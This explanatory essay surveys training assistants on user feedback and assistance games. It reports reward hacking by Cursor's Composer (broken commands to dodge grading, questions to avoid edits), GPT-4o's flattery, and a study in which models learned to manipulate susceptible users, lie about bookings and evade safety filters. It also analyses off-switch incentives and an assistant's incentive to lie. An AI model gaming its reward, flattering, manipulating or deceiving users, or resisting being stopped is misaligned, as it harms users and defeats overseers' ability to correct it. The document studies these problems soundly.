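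The second method had a win rate of 77.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, the highest of all the methods compared. The researchers also tried the rewriting method on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed out mistakes but didn't correct them. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

These results show that ordinary conversations contain useful feedback, but no live users reacted to the trained model's own answers during training. The people in WildChat had been talking to ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from the Llama model they were training. The second method also relied on a pretrained reward model.

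### A product that retrains every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on live users. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains it.

They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

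0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only if p is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises its reward will learn to make no suggestion when it is likely to be wrong. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly released a new version, collected users' responses and prepared the next training step. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours.

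The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer.

Cursor could have used a separate model of its users instead. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that Copilot hid suggestions that a small statistical model scored below 15 per cent. The score was probably an estimate of the chance that the user would accept the suggestion. Cursor's Tab has no separate predictor, but Jackson and colleagues presume that it learned to represent this chance internally.

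In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, an agent for longer programming tasks. The company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. They used real users because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer. In a comparison test on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, but a company that retrains several times a day may be able to accumulate many of them.

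Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It has to issue commands in a particular format to act on a programmer's files. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1, failure scores -1, and a discarded example counts as 0, the model gains by issuing a broken command whenever its chance of success is below one half. Tab had learned when to stay quiet from a zero score for doing nothing, whereas Composer learned to use the zero score to avoid being graded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

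Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it lost no points for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want to get things done. They compare each attempt to a bug report. Their argument is plausible for a coding agent that stops writing code, since the programmer can see that the work isn't finished, but users offer less protection against an exploit they enjoy.

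### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version.

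OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward flattery.

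Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces the frank answer's lead to 0.1. If a second change moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem, because the frank answer would still have won.

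OpenAI's checks before release also failed to catch the problem. Results from its automated tests were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive results from users. Like the reward, the trial mistakenly counted users' immediate approval as success.

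This is strong evidence that a harmful change can pass a test based on user approval. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the ratings did, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with the ratings removed.

### Training on users who reward bad advice

To isolate the effect of user feedback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. A language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained Llama on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

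They used four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking system always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure about doing something risky. The simulation gave them a good experience if they went ahead, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the dangers.
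- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers also saw it in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone would reward encouragement to drink or steal, so the researchers next divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, who had traits such as relying too much on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others were independent and did not. The model saw a short profile of each user. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice.

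In another version, the profiles did not mention gullibility and differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model still learned to use this difference. When the two groups looked identical at first, the model had to infer the type of user during the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others. Half of the users in these versions were susceptible.

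The model did much the same thing as Tab, which learned to make suggestions only when the user was likely enough to approve. Predicting approval spares programmers useless suggestions, but it let this model limit its harmful advice to the people who would reward it.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing in standard safety training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. It also improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests had often failed to detect the problem even without this safeguard. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as it had before training on user feedback, presumably because the test questions didn't include a susceptible user's profile.

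The second safeguard used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the versions tested solved the problem. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter rarely caught.

In therapy conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers and eventually blocked almost all the conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful advice. In a post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the model learned from the few conversations that got through, where slightly worse advice earned slightly higher ratings, and extrapolated to harmful advice. If this is right, developers can't make user feedback safe just by removing the worst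 examples.

The study doesn't measure how often real users reward harmful advice, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would give ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion needs only a small minority of users to do so, and there is some evidence that real users sometimes do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Anthropic reports that severe cases made up between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type. According to The Decoder, conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The analysis suggests that training on user ratings could make such conversations more common, though it does not show that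 such training caused the ones it found.

### When a system can change what people want

In these examples, the user's approval was a poor measure of what was good for them. A harder problem arises when the system changes the user's preferences and the user then sincerely approves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed this mathematically. (Micah Carroll also led the 2019 cooking study.)

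They write a person's reward function as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can affect both the situation s and θ. A system that maximises satisfaction as people report it at the time is therefore maximising

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …,

in which each action counts according to the preferences the person has at that moment. This is roughly what a recommender system does if it learns from clicks.

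In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he values the first one at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. Doing nothing leaves him as he was and earns 0. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

The total is positive for any H above 2. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he would have objected at the start.

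The effect can also build up slowly. Suppose a kitchen assistant could get a family to prefer ready meals by serving them for 20 evenings. The family's nightly ratings are 3 points lower than before during that time and 2 points higher than before from then on. The assistant loses 60 points over the 20 evenings and makes them up after another 30 dinners. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where one permanent change in preferences is possible. If people would give higher average ratings after the change than they ever could without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

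If the example used "vegetables" instead of "ready meals", the numbers would stay the same, but many parents would be delighted. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that Bob's example can be retold so that the influence seems desirable. The formal problem doesn't contain enough information to tell good influence from bad, so designers have to make that judgement themselves.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

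Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table shows how each would affect Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Objective | Which preferences count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His preferences at each moment | The system converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Making people easier to please pays off |
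| Final reward | His preferences at the end, applied to everything before | The system converts him even in a single step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | His preferences at the start | The system leaves him alone | It would keep an existing believer from changing his mind |
| Natural shifts | The preferences he would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can't aim to improve on how his views would have developed anyway |
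| Constrained real-time reward | His preferences at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | The system leaves him alone | It may allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | His preferences now, with no planning ahead | The system leaves him alone | It can favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The result depends on their choice | Someone has to decide what is correct |
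| Unambiguous desirability | Every set he could come to have | The system leaves him alone | Doing nothing may be the only option that never makes things worse |

A system that serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making that person easier to please, but it can still change them for the worse. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life if he became one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new standards.

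No planning horizon works in every case. A system that plans only one step ahead won't convert Bob, because it doesn't account for the later benefit, but it doesn't account for later costs either. Clickbait gets an immediate click and gradually makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system has to plan further ahead to avoid it.

These examples are tiny and use numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows people's preferences and how they change, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people without a theory of which preferences should count still often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing. Assistance games instead treat the person's goal as hidden and their behaviour as evidence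 about it.

### Slower signals, control groups and audits

One remedy is to wait before asking people what they think. In the Claude study, the ratings reversed, falling below average, in conversations with signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. People may rate advice more accurately once they have lived with the results. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

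Waiting makes learning much slower, though. A system that retrains every five hours can complete about 1,750 rounds a year, while one that waits a month for each judgement completes 12. Waiting also can't solve Bob's problem, because he will still approve of the change after it happens. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the final-reward objective because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

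Developers can also limit how far training moves the model by penalising drift, as in training on stored judgements. The method that Williams and colleagues used is closely related to DPO and also has a setting that controls drift, yet the harmful behaviour still appeared. A stricter limit might have prevented it, but the model would have learned less from useful feedback. Limiting drift also doesn't directly limit how much the model changes people, since a small shift in what an assistant recommends could have a large effect on someone who talks to it every day.

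A company could measure how a new system changes people by keeping some users on an older version for several months and then comparing what the two groups want, believe and do. This would give a rough estimate of how people's preferences would have developed without the new system. The comparison has to include something that the reward doesn't measure. OpenAI's trial compared versions before the April release, but it missed the flattery because it relied on ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the product. Averages could also hide serious harm to 2 per cent of users if the other 98 per cent were slightly happier.

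Separate audits can look for that harm directly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and would block a release over behavioural problems even if trials with users looked good. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that auditors should also read conversations with the kinds of users the model trained on. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. At the rates in the Claude study, auditors would have to check between 10,000 and 100,000 conversations to expect ten severe cases, which is practical only with automated help.

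Automated auditors also make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit those mistakes if the auditors' verdicts affect its reward. The booking filter was in effect an auditor whose decisions shaped the training data, and the model learned a form of manipulation that the filter missed. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one audit out of training, though they will still be tempted to keep adjusting the model until it passes.

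## Assistance games: a human model first, goals inferred later

Ratings, clicks and kept edits record how people respond to an assistant's work, so a system that maximises them can score higher by influencing how people respond. In an assistance game, the assistant instead scores well if the outcome serves the person's own goal, whether or not the person approves at the time. The assistant can't see this goal, so it has to infer it during the game from what the person does. To do this, it uses a model of how people with different goals behave, which the designers supply in advance.

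### What each player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which was also their name for it. It has two players, a human and a robot assistant, and these parts:

- a set of states s
- a set of actions for the human, aᴴ, and another for the assistant, aᴿ
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) that gives the probability of each next state
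- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, each of which describes a goal
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players share
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ), which both players know
- a discount factor γ.

Chance draws θ at the start. The human sees it and the assistant doesn't, but both try to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)].

The assistant can share the cook's reward without sharing the cook's tastes. If θ encodes that the cook wants coffee, the assistant is rewarded when the cook gets coffee, and gets no reward from having coffee itself.

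Finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is usually extremely hard. It becomes easier if the designers fix the human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ). The human is then part of the assistant's surroundings, and the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem in which some of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ. The assistant can summarise everything it has seen as a belief b(θ), which it updates after each human action:

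b′(θ) = b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′),

where the sum runs over all the possible goals θ′. The policy πᴴ is the human model, and it supplies the likelihoods. The belief update is the online adaptation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed how to turn the full game, with neither policy fixed, into a POMDP. A search then has to consider every rule by which the human might turn goals into actions. With five actions for each player and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ × 5, or about 49 million, branches at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a method that keeps only the human's best response, and points out that the original solution is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake.

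### One update with numbers

Suppose the kitchen assistant considers two possible goals. The cook either wants dinner soon, or enjoys chopping onions and is in no hurry. Chopping the onions for the cook is worth 2 points in the first case and −3 in the second. Leaving the onions alone is worth 0 in both. The assistant then sees the cook take a knife from the drawer.

| | Wants dinner soon | Enjoys chopping |
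|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of taking the knife, according to the human model | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product of the two | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Belief after | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Before the cook took the knife, chopping had an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so the assistant would have started on the onions. Now the expected value is about −0.8, so the assistant leaves them to the cook.

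### The same update with a wrong human model

If this cook is in a hurry but doesn't know that the assistant can chop, the cook will take the knife on nine evenings out of ten, as someone who enjoyed chopping would. The correct likelihood of taking the knife is therefore 0.9 for both kinds of cook. Using it would leave the assistant's belief that the cook is in a hurry at 70 per cent, and the assistant would rightly chop.

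But the assistant's human model still gives a hurried cook a 0.3 probability of taking the knife, so each evening the cook takes it, the assistant triples its odds that the cook enjoys chopping. If this happens five evenings in a row, the assistant's confidence in the wrong goal rises from 30 per cent to 56, 79, 92, 97 and then 99 per cent. An evening without the knife divides the odds by seven, but such evenings are too rare to reverse the trend. After ten evenings, nine of them with the knife, the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that the cook enjoys chopping.

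The assistant's arithmetic is correct, and its only error is the 0.3. More evidence makes things worse. Because the assistant stays away from the onions, the cook never finds out that it can chop them.

In practice, every human model contains some such error. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how far a person's behavior can depart from each standard model, such as the Boltzmann model, before the model leads to a wrong conclusion about the reward.

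The definition also assumes that people know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption. A person repeatedly chooses between options and learns from experience how good each one is, as a family trying an unfamiliar cuisine would. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards. People who do better alone aren't necessarily easier to help, because the robot benefits most from choices that reveal what the person has learned.

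### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

The task is to build a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, from a blueprint that only the human can see. The world has 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 20,000 possible actions. The human and the assistant both gain a point when an action brings the building one block closer to the blueprint, and both lose a point when an action takes it one block further away.

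The blueprints come from houses that people had built, and the researchers set some aside for testing. Houses have regular floors, walls and roofs, so a few human actions can reveal a lot about the rest of the house. Jobs such as digging the foundation require little knowledge of the blueprint, while jobs such as adding decorations require much more.

The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used form of trial-and-error reinforcement learning. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but struggled when the blueprint was hidden. The table shows how each assistant did with a simulated human builder on 1,000 test games.

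| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built | Share of the house finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | 70.8% |
| PPO | 203 | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| PPO after several adjustments | 191 | 7.2% | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% | 79.8% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO failed because its reward was too noisy. The shared reward depends partly on the human's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly, and the assistant sometimes loses a point even when its guess about the blueprint is sensible. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to be a mistake, so PPO learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing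 blocks so it could place them itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how well the game will go. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the human's next action and, for each position in the finished house, the probability of each kind of block.

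The search uses these predictions to compare plans. Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance that a position should hold stone and a 30 per cent chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chances are 40 and 60 per cent, the expected reward is −0.2, so it is better for the assistant to wait for more evidence.

The network learns to approximate Bayes' rule without applying it explicitly. During training it receives the history of a game and predicts the blueprint, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct blueprint. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match those Bayes' rule would give if every person behaved like the simulated builder. Training therefore builds the human model's likelihoods, including any mistakes, into the network. During a game the weights stay fixed and the network's memory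 holds the current belief about the blueprint. When the researchers removed the memory, the assistant was useless. When they removed only the search and let the trained network act directly, it did as well as before, so the search had mattered mainly in training.

### Choosing the simulated builder

The researchers recorded just 18 games by five people. In half of the games, an experienced player acted as the assistant. They compared eight human models. Two used only the reward, three used behaviour cloning on different parts of the recordings, and three used piKL, an existing method that combines a cloned policy with search. piKL approximately maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the cloned policy, much like the penalty for drift in RLHF.

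The table compares four of the models with people building alone. The middle column converts each model's average −log p into a probability.

| Builder | Typical probability it gave to a person's next action | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Less than 0.001% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 0.1% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all recordings | 15% | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 14% | 75% |
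| People | – | 80% |

The PPO model predicted people's actions worse than a uniform guess over all 20,000 actions. The cloned model predicted single actions best but built at half the human speed, because its small errors accumulated. piKL was slightly less accurate than the cloned model on single actions but built at human speed.

The researchers also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with the other seven. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-only models produced the worst. A human model for an assistance game evidently has to roughly match how people play whole games, as well as predict their next move.

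### The test with real builders

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants the way developers train language models. They generated 10,000 games with the cloned builder and trained a network to predict the builder's actions without seeing the blueprints. Like a code-completion program, this assistant acts when it is confident about what the person will do next. They then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced human assistant. The piKL builder needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

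Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

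This is good evidence that goal inference can work with real people in a large world, although the study was small. The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games of a human assistant to imitate, while AssistanceZero had about eight million steps of simulated practice at helping. The researchers didn't test full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge a single move, such as a step to the left.

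The task was also well suited to the method. A simulator could reproduce it, a program could score it against the blueprint, and a collection of houses supplied a realistic prior. Under those conditions, 18 recorded games were enough human data. The conditions don't all hold for a goal such as a family's idea of a good evening, which has no blueprint to score against and no collection of examples to supply a prior.

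### People who act to be understood

The piKL builder planned as if the assistant would do nothing. Real people may choose actions partly to show a helper what they want, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games they should. In one of their examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, but only the person knows θ.

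Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with no idea of its value. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 points on their own choice and gains 3.2 from the robot's.

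An assistant that assumes people act as if they were alone can therefore misread them even if they never make a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) shows how badly it can misread them. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places one block and the robot places the last.

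Someone building A must place a block at the side, and someone building B will do so half the time. If the robot's prior belief in A is b, then after seeing a block at the side its belief is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is below one third, this is below one half. With b = 0.2, for example, it is 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. The robot also completes B if the person puts a block on top, so a person who wants A has no move that will get it.

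Both players can solve this by thinking one step further. Someone who wants B can start on top, which makes the goal clear without hindering it. If the robot expects this, it can be certain that a person who puts a block at the side wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible play in any game where each goal has its own signal and signalling does not hinder the goal. Computing that play is no harder than planning with a known goal.

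The method was tested by calculation, assuming people who reason almost perfectly. It would have trouble with people who build without thinking about the robot. With b = 0.2, the ordinary robot fails everyone who wants A, which is 20 per cent of people. The new robot fails nobody if everyone deliberately signals what they want, but if nobody does, it fails the half of B-builders who start at the side, which is 40 per cent of people. It does better overall only if more than half of those who want B signal deliberately, and only human data can show whether that many do.

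Timing matters in longer tasks too. *MindZero* (2026), which also has a block-building task, notes that a helper is of little use if it infers the goal late, and is set back badly if it commits early to the wrong goal and has to switch.

### Replacing the human model with a reward signal

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues studied whether a person and an assistant could learn to cooperate without any human model built in advance. The two play many short rounds. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward.

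With the researchers' learning rules, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Halving any shortfall from that level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the pair agree a code beforehand. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

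The assistant doesn't need a human model here because it sees the true reward after every round. A kitchen assistant would need an accurate score for every dinner, which families don't supply. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning rule, so it doesn't cover people who behave differently.

### Why an uncertain assistant would let people stop it

Supporters of assistance games also value them for safety. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to stop it. If U is the action's value to the person and π(U) the probability that the person allows it, the robot's incentive to let the person decide is

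Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

In the onion example, before the cook takes the knife, chopping without permission is worth 0.5 points. If the assistant proposes chopping and the cook always decides correctly, the assistant chops only for a hurried cook, which is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. The incentive to propose first is the difference, 0.9 points. This incentive is never negative when the person decides correctly, because they stop only harmful actions.

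The incentive weakens if people make mistakes and the assistant is confident. Suppose the cook gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and the assistant is 97 per cent sure that the cook is in a hurry. Chopping at once is worth 1.85 points and proposing it is worth 1.74, so the assistant chops without asking. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would lead an assistant with a wrong human model to override a competent adult.

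*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are imperfect, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. But too much uncertainty makes a robot keep deferring, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that such a robot is too inefficient to be useful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers what happens when designers write the wrong formula for the reward, so that no value of θ describes the person correctly. An assistant could then become certain of θ and stop deferring while still being wrong about what the person wants.

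### Whether the incentive to deceive disappears

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the person's real goal rather than their feedback. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a supporting example. An assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, worth 1 point if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't, or skip it for 0. Without a log of the installation, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user skips it. With a log, the user runs it only when the installation has worked, and the expected value is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on the log and reveals its failures, whereas under RLHF an assistant can gain by hiding error messages.

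The argument requires the training score to measure the real goal, as it does in Minecraft, where the program has the blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that a second model, which knows the user's task, should judge the result. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score, but it could get a high one by fooling the judge. Training might then teach it to look for what the judge rewards, as seems to have happened with the later versions of o3. The proposal therefore protects the user from deception only as far as the judge and the task description are reliable.

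It also requires a correct human model and prior. Suppose the assistant has watched the hurried cook for five evenings and is 99 per cent sure that the cook enjoys chopping. The cook then says, "Could you do the onions tonight?" If, in the human model, hurried cooks ask this half the time and cooks who enjoy chopping ask it a fifth of the time out of politeness, the assistant is still 98 per cent sure, so it expects the cook to be better off if it refuses. If claiming that its blade needs cleaning would avoid an argument, the assistant has an incentive to lie, even though the cook doesn't want to do the chopping.

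Even an assistant that makes no such errors may gain by hiding information. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for this:

- The assistant may know something it can't say. In one example, it knows which versions of a program will work on the user's computer, and can communicate this only by removing the others from the list the user sees.
- It may want to learn what the user prefers. It could disguise a choice between two similar machines as a choice between two different ones, and see which the user picks.
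- It may want to make a decision easier for someone who makes mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings, one of which is worth nothing and the other either 1 or 7 points. A summary says which is better, and the full manual also says by how much. Under the Boltzmann model, the user earns 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because small differences lead to more mistakes.

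If both sides can communicate freely, the first two reasons disappear in theory, but talking takes time and people misunderstand each other. Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference rather than deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Few users will know the policy, though, and someone who discovered that a choice had been fake would probably feel deceived.

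An assistance game removes the assistant's incentive to make a good impression without meeting the person's goal, provided that the score, the human model and the prior are right. RLHF does not remove this incentive, even when its raters are honest and careful, because they can reward only what they notice.

### Asking or acting in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating messages as the actions in an assistance game, with one language model as the human and another as the judge. CollabLLM's training already had a simulated user with a hidden goal and a score for the whole conversation, but its assistant kept no explicit belief about the goal.

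*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that requires no training. At each turn, a language model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how the user would answer a possible question, how the answer would change its belief about what the user wants, and how much that would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering.

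In the onion example, after the cook takes the knife once, the assistant's best action without asking is to leave the onions, which is worth 0 points. An honest answer would let it chop in the 44 per cent of cases in which the cook is in a hurry, so the question is worth 0.44 × 2 = 0.88 points, less the penalty for asking. After five evenings with the wrong human model, the same question is worth only about 0.02 points, because the assistant has become sure of the wrong goal and has almost no reason to ask.

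In cooking tasks with simulated users who had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this adjustment, and they asked fewer questions when given longer to think, apparently because they put the extra effort into the answer.

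No real users took part. In the question-answering test, human checkers agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But Naous and colleagues found that simulated users like these tend to be more direct and cooperative than people. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may miss a question that is useful only because of the one it leads to.

The 56 to 59 per cent came from a version that also received examples of other users' preferences. For users it hadn't seen before, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 per cent of preferences without those examples and 56 per cent with them. The method and the language model were the same in both cases, so information about other people helped the system work out what a new person wanted.

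## Fitting a shared preference model to one person

Examples of other users' preferences helped REVOIR with new users because people share many preferences. The same examples could lead it to a wrong first guess about someone with unusual preferences. How much they help overall depends on how alike users are and how quickly the system can correct a wrong guess.

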